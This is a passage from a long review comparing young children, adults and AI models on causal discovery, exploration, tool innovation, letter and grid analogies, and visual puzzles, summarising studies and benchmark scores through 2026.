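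The researchers think the children were considering rules the programs ignored, such as that order matters or that the box works only some of the time. If so, some of the children's apparent inefficiency comes from knowing that real toys can be fussy or unreliable. This is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of example sequences. The researchers did not fit a model with the extra rules, and a child who forgot her earlier results or liked the music would also repeat her attempts.

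The programs in this study calculated the ideal strategy rather than learning it. A trained agent would need a reward, and Kosoy and colleagues point out that the obvious one, for turning on the box, would fail. The agent would put every block on the box each time and never find out which ones mattered.

### Trained agents on the same task

In a companion study, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested agents that did have to learn, rewarding them for correctly identifying which blocks were blickets. The task was easier than the children's in some ways, because the agents received each block as a symbol they did not have to see and could place several blocks in one action.

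After up to three million steps of training, the best agents did well on the rules they had practised, but none did well on rules held back from training. In one test, agents trained only on two-block rules and then faced both kinds. They quickly worked out which kind of rule a new box followed, but not which blocks were blickets. The researchers suggest that the agents had memorised particular patterns, and that with so few possible rules, the training may not have been varied enough for an agent to learn anything more general.

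The children also had more varied experience. They saw only three demonstrations on each of two boxes, but they had spent four or five years with switches, lids and toys. The agents had encountered only blicket detectors, and in some tests only one kind. The agents' failure shows that this training did not produce a reusable overhypothesis, but the same algorithms might perform differently after experience as varied as a child's.

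One system, the decision transformer, did poorly largely because it explored too little. It learns from recordings of earlier play and chooses actions it predicts will earn a high reward. With recordings of random play, it averaged 0.16 points out of a possible 3. With 15 steps of forced exploration before the quiz, it averaged 2.37, which suggests it could use the evidence fairly well once it had some.

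The study also gave two language models, GPT-3 and PaLM, written descriptions of the demonstrations and a full set of results for the new box. When the demonstrations had made both rules clear, the models usually identified the right kind of rule, but GPT-3 often named too many blocks, including some that belonged to other boxes.

### Language models as experimenters

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models run their own tests in a text game version of the task. The game had four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The model moved one object at a time and read whether the light was on.

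The researchers scored exploration by information gain, which measures how much a test reduces uncertainty. With four objects and two kinds of rule, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible explanations. If all are equally likely, a test that narrows N₁ explanations to N₂ yields log₂(N₁/N₂) bits, so cutting 32 to 16 yields one bit.

The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse with the two-block rule than with the one-block rule. A program that always chose the most informative move solved both rules perfectly in similar numbers of moves, so the two-block rule was not inherently harder to discover. Most of the models still made mistakes on the two-block rule when given the program's observations instead of their own. DeepSeek's reasoning model was the exception and answered almost perfectly.

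GX-Chen and colleagues then gave the models ambiguous evidence like that shown to four-year-olds and adults in earlier experiments. When the evidence hinted that a machine needed two blocks, the children tended to accept that rule. Most of the models, like the adults, leaned towards the rule that one block was enough. The researchers suspect that the models learned this tendency from text written mostly by adults, though they did not test this by changing the training text.

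They corrected this by having the models list many possible explanations, treat them as equally likely, and choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough explanations on the list, the models did as well on two-block rules as on one-block rules. The models had therefore been able to represent and test the two-block rule all along, but their expectations had kept them from considering it properly, much as in the worked example above.

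Newer models needed less help. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and six language models a version with four objects, two of them causes. The researchers called the causes "nexioms" to make the task less recognisable. This was sensible because language models have probably trained on descriptions of blicket experiments, from which they would have learned that a box might need two blocks. Answers counted as correct only if they named both the right objects and the right rule.

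| Player | Two-block rule | One-block rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

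Samiei and colleagues conclude that language models still lag behind the best human explorers on two-block rules. But they define the best humans as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten that group's accuracy. GPT-5 did better than the average adult and, in the trials it solved, used slightly fewer tests.

In earlier research, adults only watched someone else's tests, which may explain some of their apparent disadvantage against preschoolers. The study had another group of adults do the same. With the two-block rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who experimented. In a further group, people proposed their own tests but saw the results of another person's, and only 12% succeeded.

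Later in 2025 and in 2026, the standard task became too easy for some systems. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard case under either rule. The instructions named both rules, so the model did not need to form its own overhypothesis.

The researchers, who work at the company Amigo AI, therefore made a harder version in which the rule changed without warning after the third success. The model got 96 of 110 games right. In 12 of its 14 failures, it had stopped right after the third success, before it could see any sign of a change. When it did see evidence of the change, it found the new rule in 79 of 81 games. When the new rule needed three blocks at once, the model's success rate fell to 80%. It reached 100% with a harness that guided its testing and warned it when an established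 rule seemed to have failed.

Neither of these 2026 studies tested children. The evidence that four-year-olds are more open than language models to two-block rules comes from models of early 2025, and given GPT-5's results, that difference may not hold for newer models.

### Exploring a world with no stated goal

A blicket detector allows only a few actions, whereas *Crafter* is a much richer game, similar to *Minecraft*, in which players gather materials, make tools, find food and fight off monsters. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared adults, children and reinforcement-learning agents in a simplified version. The players had no stated rules and had to find out what was possible. They saw a video about the buttons, were told nothing about goals or scores, and could play for up to 20 minutes.

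The researchers recruited 51 children aged six to twelve, but the game was too hard for the youngest. They analysed data from 26 children aged eight or over (average age 9.4) and 24 adults. Each agent trained for a million steps. One kind of agent earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar areas, another for visiting varied situations, and a third for staying alive and unlocking the game's achievements, such as making a tool. A program that acted at random served as a baseline.

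Exploration scores included the share of achievements a player unlocked and the share of the map they visited. The researchers also calculated three broader measures, each of which engineers have used to set agents' rewards.

| Measure | What it captures | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, −Σ p(s) log p(s) | How varied the player's situations are; p(s) is the share of time spent in situation s | Equal time in eight situations gives 3 bits, and staying in one gives 0 |
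| Information gain, based on log(1 + N) | How much is new; N is how often the player has tried an action in a situation | The first try adds about 0.69 and the tenth about 0.10 |
| Empowerment | How much the player's choice of action determines what happens next | Two actions with two different, certain results give 1 bit, and actions that change nothing give 0 |

Adults beat the children on every exploration score except breadth, which is higher for players who complete the easier achievements before moving on. They also beat the two kinds of agent rewarded for exploring on every score, including breadth. The researchers list no significant difference between children and agents in these scores. The agents rewarded for achievements unlocked about as many per game as the adults did, which suggests that much depends on the choice of reward.

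The larger difference was in speed, with agents needing more than 100 times as many actions as people to reach similar scores. But 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played *Minecraft* before, whereas the agents started with no prior experience. Much of the children's speed may therefore be due to near transfer from a very similar game. The agents did have the advantage of receiving labels for everything on the screen, so they did not have to recognise it themselves.

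Children and adults who scored higher on entropy and empowerment also tended to unlock more achievements, while information gain showed no such pattern. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that rewards based on entropy could guide an agent's early exploration, and rewards based on empowerment could guide it later. The correlation is weaker support for this than it seems, because achievements may have raised the scores rather than the other way round. A situation, as they define it, includes what the player is carrying, so making a new tool automatically creates new situations and tends to raise entropy.

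The children also talked to themselves about twice as much as the adults. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who more often stated a goal, such as "I need meat!", unlocked more achievements per game. The correlation was 0.8, but ten children are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a larger study is needed to test it.

### Choosing an unusual tool

Exploration can show a child that objects have uses nobody has taught her. Someone without a compass can draw a circle by tracing round the bottom of a teapot, if she notices that its shape makes it useful for the same purpose. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) tested whether people and language models could make this kind of substitution, and compared it with an imitation task that required only knowledge of conventional tools.

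People scored 84.9% on imitation and GPT-4 scored 83.3%, according to *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025). On innovation, adults scored 95.7%, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and the older GPT-3.5 58.9%. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from text might not be enough for this kind of innovation.

*Reasoning about Affordances* disputes that reading. Children scored 9.3 percentage points above GPT-4 but 10.5 below adults, and nobody took the gap between children and adults as evidence that children cannot innovate. It presents GPT-4's result as rapid progress, since earlier research had found that GPT-3 was only moderately sensitive to what objects can be used for.

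The objection has some merit, but the contrast between the two tasks is more informative than the gap on either one. GPT-4 did about as well as people at imitation but worse at innovation, as Yiu and colleagues predicted. The drop was only 7.4 points, though, and the model dates from 2023. The children had also handled many everyday objects, while GPT-4 had encountered them mainly through text, so the difference may again come from experience.

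### Imitation, innovation and AI discoveries

Gopnik, who worked on most of the studies in this section, concludes from them that language models are "cultural technologies", like writing, libraries and search engines. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, she argues that such technologies give people access to information others have created, and that it is a mistake to think of the models as individual intelligent agents. Children, by contrast, act on the world, see what happens and revise their beliefs, so they can learn things that nobody has told them.

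An article from the John Templeton Foundation describes how Gopnik contrasts this view with the legend of the golem, a clay creature that comes to life and escapes control. She prefers the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers claim to make soup from a stone while the villagers supply all the real ingredients. For AI, the ingredients are what people have written and drawn. In July, Gopnik (2026) returned to both stories in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* and added a third, about a digital child.

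The blicket results are some evidence against this view. GPT-5 could not have learned from any text which two objects worked in a particular game. It had to choose tests, look at the results and draw a conclusion, which is what Gopnik admires in children. She could reply that people had supplied the important part, the idea that a machine might need one cause or two, in the instructions or the training text. A model would meet this objection if it discovered a kind of rule that nobody had described to it.

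The broad claim that AI transmits knowledge but does not discover it is no longer true, and stronger evidence against it comes from mathematics. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose computer programs, automatic tests score them, and the models build on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. People did not already know this result, so a system that only passed on their knowledge could not have produced it.

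A narrower version of the claim may still be right. Gopnik and her co-authors argued in 2023 that training on large amounts of text and images might not be enough, and current systems also train by reinforcement and can try out ideas and check them. Mathematical discoveries also differ from a child's, most of which are new only to her rather than to everyone. A mathematician, human or artificial, can check an idea by proof, but a child who wants to know why a toy has stopped working has to experiment on it.

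Experiments in the world can also produce misleading data, and language models have been much less successful when they do. *CausalGame*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, tested 29 leading language-model agents in games where each agent plays a drone designer who has to run experiments and separate causes from coincidences. The games included problems that scientists often face, such as measurement errors and hidden causes, and the agents consistently failed to work out the underlying relationships. Children have not played these games, so the results are evidence about what the agents lacked, but not about whether a child would do better.

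## Analogies with familiar and unfamiliar materials

In the blicket and drone games, players have to gather their own evidence. An analogy puzzle supplies the evidence in an example, so the solver only has to find the rule and apply it to something new. Researchers can therefore keep the rule the same and change the materials. For example, a child might solve a puzzle with ordinary letters, then one with the same rule in a made-up alphabet. She has transferred the rule if she does equally well on both, and the size of any drop in her score shows how much she relied on knowing the letters.

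Testing each solver on both familiar and unfamiliar materials measures transfer more directly than the arena game did, because it compares each solver with itself. A model may be better at puzzles than a child and still show a larger drop in performance when the materials change.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other language models on "counterfactual tasks", which are altered versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. The models did better than chance on most of them, but the researchers concluded that the models' ability depended partly on procedures that worked only for the usual versions.

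*Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* compared eight language models with 14,006 Dutch children aged seven to twelve, who had solved puzzles online such as "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to…". The models did at least as well as the children. Young children often answer "egg", because eggs go with chickens. But coops go with chickens too, so with familiar materials like these, even the right answer, "coop", may come from association rather than from the relation between a horse and its stable.

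### One puzzle in three alphabets

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, used letter-string analogies, a kind of puzzle that Douglas Hofstadter introduced in 1984. They wrote five puzzles in the Latin alphabet and repeated them in Greek letters and in an invented alphabet that begins `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`. This is one of the five:

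| Alphabet | Example | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | a b changes to a c | What does g h change to? | g i |
| Greek | α β changes to α γ | What does ζ η change to? | ζ θ |
| Symbols | `* @` changes to `* %` | What does `~ $` change to? | `~ {` |

In the Latin version, the first letter stays the same and the last moves one place forward in the alphabet, so h becomes i. The symbol version applies the same rule to an ordered list of symbols, in which `%` comes after `@` and `$` becomes `{`. A solver who thinks of an alphabet as any ordered list can do both versions, while one who knows only that i follows h can do just the Latin one.

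The researchers tested 42 children aged seven to nine at a Dutch school, 62 adults and four language models. Each model took the test about as many times as there were people in a group, with the letters shifted slightly each time. The children saw Greek letters and were told they were a secret code. The models received the letters' names (alpha, beta and so on) because they could already recite the alphabet in that form.

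| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols | Change from Latin to symbols (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% | +1 |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% | +5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% | −22 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% | −37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% | −46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% | −52 |

GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than the children with ordinary letters and 19 points lower with symbols. A general difference in puzzle-solving skill can't explain this reversal. Practice may have helped the children, since the same five rules came up in the same order in each alphabet, but the models had a similar opportunity because the researchers kept the earlier questions and answers in their context.

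The models also made different errors from the people. Suppose a b changes to a c c, and the task is to change g h in the same way. Most people answer g i i, but a solver could also copy the new letters literally and answer g c c. None of the people did this, while the models did it in 5% to 21% of their answers. Stevenson and colleagues acknowledge that the literal answer is defensible. Counting it as correct would raise GPT-4o's average across the three alphabets from 65% to 78%, compared with 66% for the children. The children's errors were usually further from the expected answer, so children who missed the rule tended to miss it completely.

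The researchers ran two follow-up tests to find out why the models struggled. In one, they gave the models an ordered list and asked which item came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did well in all three alphabets, even though its analogy scores had fallen. Llama did well with Latin and Greek letters but not with symbols, so it may have lacked a skill the puzzles required.

The other follow-up tested each rule separately. The models could repeat a symbol in any alphabet, a task that doesn't require knowing the alphabet's order. With the invented alphabet, they struggled to move backwards or two places forward. Stevenson and colleagues concluded that the models, unlike the children, could not flexibly extend their concept of an alphabet to a new list.

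### Weak abstraction or trouble with counting?

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy problems. They concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. Critics replied that it might have relied on similar material in its training text.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave people and GPT-4 analogy problems with altered alphabets, in which between two and twenty letters were moved to new positions or the letters were replaced with symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets and did about equally well on each. GPT-4 averaged 45%, and its accuracy fell sharply as the alphabets became less familiar.

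People's transfer was also limited. When the problems included one further change, such as a longer string or doubled letters, people's average dropped to 36%, and they did much worse with symbols than with letters.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered another explanation for models' errors with shuffled alphabets. They argued that solving these problems requires working out each letter's position, and language models of the time were known to be bad at counting. A model could therefore understand the analogy and still give the wrong letter.

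They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. In one problem, q a h v changed to q a h m, and the question was what k w b f should change to. GPT-4 wrote code to look up each letter's position, counting from zero. The letters q, a, h and v were at 12, 13, 14 and 15, and m was at 17, so the last letter had moved two places. The letter f was at position 6, and position 8 held t, which gave the correct answer, k w b t.

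GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could use code, solving 70 of 120 problems, and significantly worse when it couldn't. With code, it did equally well on a new shuffled alphabet that could not have been in the training data.

Lewis and Mitchell disagree that these problems require counting, because a solver can continue a sequence by seeing which letter comes next in the list, without knowing its numerical position. They had also tested models on this, and GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time in every alphabet and the previous one at least 97% of the time. Claude 3.5's success at naming neighbouring symbols also supports their objection.

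Lewis and Mitchell's best evidence that difficulty with counting does not fully explain GPT-4's errors comes from a different puzzle, a three-by-three grid of numbers with one missing. When they moved the blank from its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. Moving the blank adds no counting, and GPT-4 could say where it was. Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected GPT-4 or people. GPT-4 therefore had trouble with some unfamiliar formats that had nothing to do with counting, but unfamiliar symbols alone did not always lower its accuracy.

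The experiment with code doesn't settle the dispute either, because it changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only the answer, but the version with code could write out its reasoning at length, which may explain some of the improvement. Code did seem to matter in one group of ten problems, where GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. It got nine of them wrong without using code to measure the gap, and the tenth right after using it.

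The other studies also gave models little or no room to write out their reasoning. Stevenson and colleagues limited each reply to ten tokens (words or pieces of words). Without writing down intermediate steps, a model that could find one neighbouring symbol might still fail to find a rule and apply it. The low scores therefore show that these models could not transfer the rules under those conditions, but they do not show that the models had no concept of an ordered list.

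### Shuffled alphabets in 2026

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models the kinds of problem that Webb's group had used, again with a shuffled alphabet. Each model attempted 600 problems with adjacent letters and 600 that involved skipping a letter.

| Model | Adjacent letters | Skipping a letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
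| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

On the problems that skipped a letter, four of the five models beat the adults in the earlier study, who had scored 51.5%. The best models no longer fail on shuffled alphabets. The set-up Long and colleagues describe has settings for how much a model reasons before answering, but no tool for running code. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% with adjacent letters. This supports the claim by Webb's group that language models can solve such analogies, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 had failed because of counting.

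The remaining errors may also overstate the weaker models' difficulty. Qwen scored 3% and GLM 7% on problems that required repairing a wrong letter in a sequence that skipped letters. In the earlier study, GPT-4 with code got all ten problems of this kind wrong, but each answer followed an alternative rule that also fitted the example.

Sorting problems can be ambiguous in the same way. If x k l y w changes to x y l k w, the rule may be to put the letters in order or to swap the second and fourth. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer and did not examine other answers, so some of the models' low scores may come from choosing a different rule.

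Their study did not include children, ordinary letters or invented symbols, so it can't show how much each model's score drops from familiar to unfamiliar materials. GPT-5.4's drop can hardly be large, since it made almost no mistakes with the unfamiliar alphabet. However, the problems had been public for more than two years, so the newer models may have been trained on some of them.

### Changes to everyday objects

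Three-year-olds can't do letter puzzles, but they can see that a toy has got bigger and expect another toy to change in the same way. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of reasoning with 1,400 changes to pictures of household objects and toys. An object changes colour or size, turns, flips into its mirror image, or has one or two copies added or removed.

Each puzzle has up to three multiple-choice questions:

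- **What changed?** For example, the number of objects.
- **How did it change?** For example, one object was added. Only solvers who got the previous question right see this one.
- **What would happen to a new object?** The solver picks one of three pictures.

The researchers tested 250 adults and 42 children aged three to five, with each child doing ten puzzles. The children did clearly better than chance on all three questions, and the adults were nearly perfect. Four models that accept images (OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4V, and the smaller LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS) could usually tell what had changed. All but LLaVA-1.5 did this better than the children on colour and rotation. The models did worse at describing how it had changed, and worse still at choosing the picture.

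The best model, o1, did well with colour and size but fell short of the children on number and reflection. A lack of room to reason is unlikely to explain this gap, because o1 is designed to reason before it answers and its output length was unlimited. The models also tended to answer differently when given the same puzzle again, especially for number, rotation and reflection.

The models often chose the wrong picture for these harder changes even when the researchers gave them the correct rule, so failure to find the rule can't be the whole problem. A model given the rule that a shoe should turn by 90 degrees still has to recognise the picture of the turned shoe, and it may fail at that without being poor at analogy. Children have turned real shoes over in their hands, while models are trained mostly on flat images and text. Yiu and colleagues suspect that this training leaves models with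 a poor understanding of three-dimensional space, though they did not compare models with different training.

The young children in the study could not transfer the rules very far. The researchers gave ten children a harder version for adults, in which the new object starts in a different state from the object in the example, such as a different size or orientation. None of the ten did better than chance. The children who did well on the main test were applying a rule to a new object in a closely matching situation, which is fairly near transfer.

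*Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues, 2026), a study of puzzle-solving software, reports in an appendix how three models did on 700 of these puzzles. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

| Model | What changed | How it changed | Picture for the new object | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3% | 81.9% | 87.0% | 76.0% |
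| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 81.0% | 39.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 65.1% | 54.9% | 35.1% |

Gemini was better at choosing the picture than at describing the change, so scores no longer fall steadily from one question to the next for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could usually describe the change but chose the correct picture only slightly more often than the 33% expected from guessing. A written hint about the kind of change raised that score to 57%. The results are not broken down by type of change, so they don't show whether number and reflection were still the hardest.

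Models from 2025 still had difficulty with longer chains of changes. In *VisAnalog* (2026), which uses photographs of natural scenes, OpenAI's o3 fell from 77% on the first of four levels to 31% on the fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 71% to 29%. A small sample of people scored 100% on the first level and 90% on the others.

### Children and coloured grids

Chollet's original puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), use grids of coloured squares. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and draws the result for a new grid. Most are too hard for young children, so Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024), in *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?*, made two easier sets of eight puzzles. Each puzzle has a single example. One set uses three-by-three grids and simple ideas such as colour and position, and the other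 uses five-by-five grids and ideas such as inside and outside.

Visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam solved the puzzles on tablets. After exclusions, the analysis included 144 people and 26 language models for the simple set, and 88 people and 20 models for the harder one.

| Solver | Three-by-three grids | Five-by-five grids |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 3 to 5 | 17% | Not tested |
| Ages 6 to 8 | 50% | 56% |
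| Ages 9 to 11 | 74% | 74% |
| Ages 12 and over | 80% | 65% |
| Average language model | 33% | 12% |

The six- to eight-year-olds probably did better on the harder set because only those who wanted to continue attempted it. Some parents also helped, despite instructions not to. The average for the models includes many small ones, so it is a poor measure of the best systems of the time. GPT-4 and a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 did best on the five-by-five grids, but three of those eight puzzles were not solved by any model.

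Opiełka and colleagues then had two people classify every wrong answer without knowing who or what had produced it. They found three main kinds of error:

- **Copying:** the answer repeats all or most of one of the grids in the puzzle. This was common among the models and children under nine, and rare among older people and the GPT models.
- **Concept errors:** the answer uses the right idea but gets a detail wrong, such as moving a square too far. People made these much more often than models did.
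- **Matrix errors:** the answer combines the grids mechanically, for example by including every coloured square from all of them. These were more common among models.

Two of the puzzles had two valid solutions, one based on inside versus outside and one on deleting certain rows or columns. People used the first in 115 of their 141 correct answers, and models used it in one of seven. The researchers conclude that the models were not forming abstract concepts. But seven answers is a very small sample, and the models received the grids as numbers, one for each colour. Some models did arithmetic on these numbers, a mistake nobody looking at colours would make, such as subtracting teal (4) from purple (6) to get orange (2).

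The researchers note that GPT-4V made many matrix errors even though it was given the pictures. But it was also given the numbers, so the format could still have caused those errors. Other comparisons don't always show models making cruder mistakes than people. *H-ARC* (2024) tested 1,729 adults on the original puzzles and found that people solved more of them than the best machines of the time, but that the machines made less severe errors by most measures.

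More recent models do clearly better on this kind of puzzle. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles around sixteen concepts, including inside and outside, and tested models whose weights anyone can download. The best, Qwen 3.5 27B, drew 63% of the grids correctly. The puzzles differ from the children's but are generally not easier, and the average 2024 model had scored only 12% on the five-by-five grids.

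Each of the new puzzles has ten test grids, so it is possible to check whether a model's rule works every time. Every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A solver who either fully understood a rule or missed it completely would have got all ten right on about 63%. The models must therefore often have had a rule that worked for only some grids, or made mistakes in applying the right one.

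Qwen scored lowest on puzzles about counting (33%), telling whether things are the same or different (36%), and order (40%). It scored 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid. Mondorf and colleagues did not test the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these weaknesses may not apply to them. But *ARCANA* (2026) did test GPT-5.2 and a version of Google's Gemini, on problems that included puzzles about things such as pendulums, clocks and tides. Even the strongest models solved only some of the problems, and most models did worse when they received pictures along with the text.

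## Visual and spatial tasks that young children solve

To solve a picture analogy, a child or model has to see the pictures accurately and work out a rule. Some researchers have tried to test visual perception more directly, with tasks such as following a tangled line to its end. At the start of 2026, most leading vision-language models did worse on these tasks than three-year-olds.

A child may have had more views in total, but the models were trained on far more varied pictures and still did worse, so a shortage of pictures can't explain the gap. The cause must be something else, such as the kind of pictures the models learned from, the way they process an image, or the way they have to answer.

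### Mazes, shadows and stacked blocks

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions, each about a different picture. The researchers started with about 100 examples based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then searched the internet for similar pictures. The questions cover four skills: telling similar things apart, following lines and paths, imagining three-dimensional structures, and continuing visual patterns.

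Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered every question and averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Gemini's results varied widely from task to task:

| Task | What the solver does | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines observation | Trace curves through crossings | 100% | 83.3% |
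| Logic patterns | Choose the picture that continues a pattern | 100% | 67.9% |
| 3D views | Choose how a structure looks from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% |
| Maze | Find the way through | 95.0% | 30.0% |
| Count 3D blocks | Count stacked cubes, including hidden ones | 100% | 20.5% |
| Find the same | Spot identical figures among similar ones | 80.0% | 14.7% |
| Connect the lines | Follow a winding line to its end | 89.5% | 13.2% |

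For the much smaller comparison with children, Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from a single school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Each group had one 45-minute class period. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini scored consistently above that level, and it was still about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds.

A gap of 20 percentage points on a 20-question test is four questions, so a different selection of questions could have changed it noticeably. Twenty questions also can't represent the whole set, which has 22 types of question. The paper's statement that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks "effortlessly" is too strong. They must have scored below 80%, because Gemini beat them but trailed the six-year-olds by 20 points.

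Chen and colleagues describe these as skills that people develop before language, but every child in the study was old enough to talk, and many had probably practised them. Mazes and spot-the-difference pictures are common in children's books, and the first examples were based on children's textbooks. A six-year-old's success may therefore be near transfer from puzzles she has done at home or at school. The models may have had some practice too, since the pictures came from the internet.

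### Squeezing a picture into words

Chen and colleagues attribute the models' failures to a "verbalization bottleneck". They think the models turn a picture into language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever language can't express. A model would retain that the picture shows a red car on a road, for example, but lose the exact curve of an edge.

They illustrate this with Gemini's written reasoning. In one puzzle, winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described each line's route in words, switched to the wrong line at a crossing, and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. In another, it had to find the piece that filled a gap in a shape. It compared the pieces by features such as a "shoulder" and a narrow "neck", and chose one with the wrong outline.

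This description of how the models work is too simple. The strings of numbers a model makes from a picture can hold details that nobody has words for. The model may lose a detail when it makes these numbers, or keep it but fail to use it when reasoning in text. Gemini's written reasoning can't show which happened, because it may not be a full record of how the model reached its answer.

The scores only partly fit the explanation. GPT-5.2 did best on patterns, where a solver can often put the rule into words. But Gemini scored 83.3% on tracing curves, though on only a few questions, and that is hard to explain if no model that reasons in language can follow a line.

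Chen and colleagues also collected 1,400 more questions of the same general kind and used them to train a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The new questions were easier overall. Before training, the model got 34.2% of them right, compared with 13.1% of the original test.

| Part of the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
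| All questions | 13.1% | 17.9% |
| Completing flat patterns | 23.3% | 45.0% |
| Logic patterns | 11.9% | 26.2% |
| Rotation patterns | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| All line and path tasks | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| Connect the lines | 12.3% | 3.5% |

The overall gain is about 19 more correct answers out of 388. The model improved on most types of question but not on lines and paths. Chen and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mainly encourages longer reasoning in words, which is least useful for following a line. That is a reasonable reading, but the model got worse at rotation patterns, which should be fairly easy to describe in words. Each of these tasks has few questions, so some of the changes are probably due to chance.

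A more direct test is to let a model draw its answer. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions for three image-generating programs, which could answer by tracing a route or circling the odd one out. All three scored zero on mazes and tangled lines, the tasks where drawing should help most if having to answer in words were the main problem. The best program, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% of all the questions right.

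The programs that drew their answers were different from the ones that answered in words, and the marking was strict, since a route through a maze had to match the reference answer exactly. So the result shows that replacing words with drawings was not enough, but it doesn't rule out a bottleneck in the reasoning.

### Scores later in 2026

Within months, newer models did far better on the full set of 388 questions. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* (2026) gives scores for five models that could use Python. Moonshot had also tested an earlier model, *Kimi K2.6*, with and without Python. In August, Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, published results for two of its small models, including one tested with and without "CI", which appears to stand for code interpreter, a tool for running programs.

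| Solver | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94.1% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 85.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, January | 49.7% | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | – |

The best model with code, Claude Fable 5, scores within four points of adults and about 40 points above Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Six-year-olds beat Gemini by about half that margin on the short test, so Claude Fable 5 would probably beat them on it, though the published scores cover only the full set. In January 2026 it was reasonable to claim that vision-language models can't do what a six-year-old does on these puzzles, but by the summer it no longer was.

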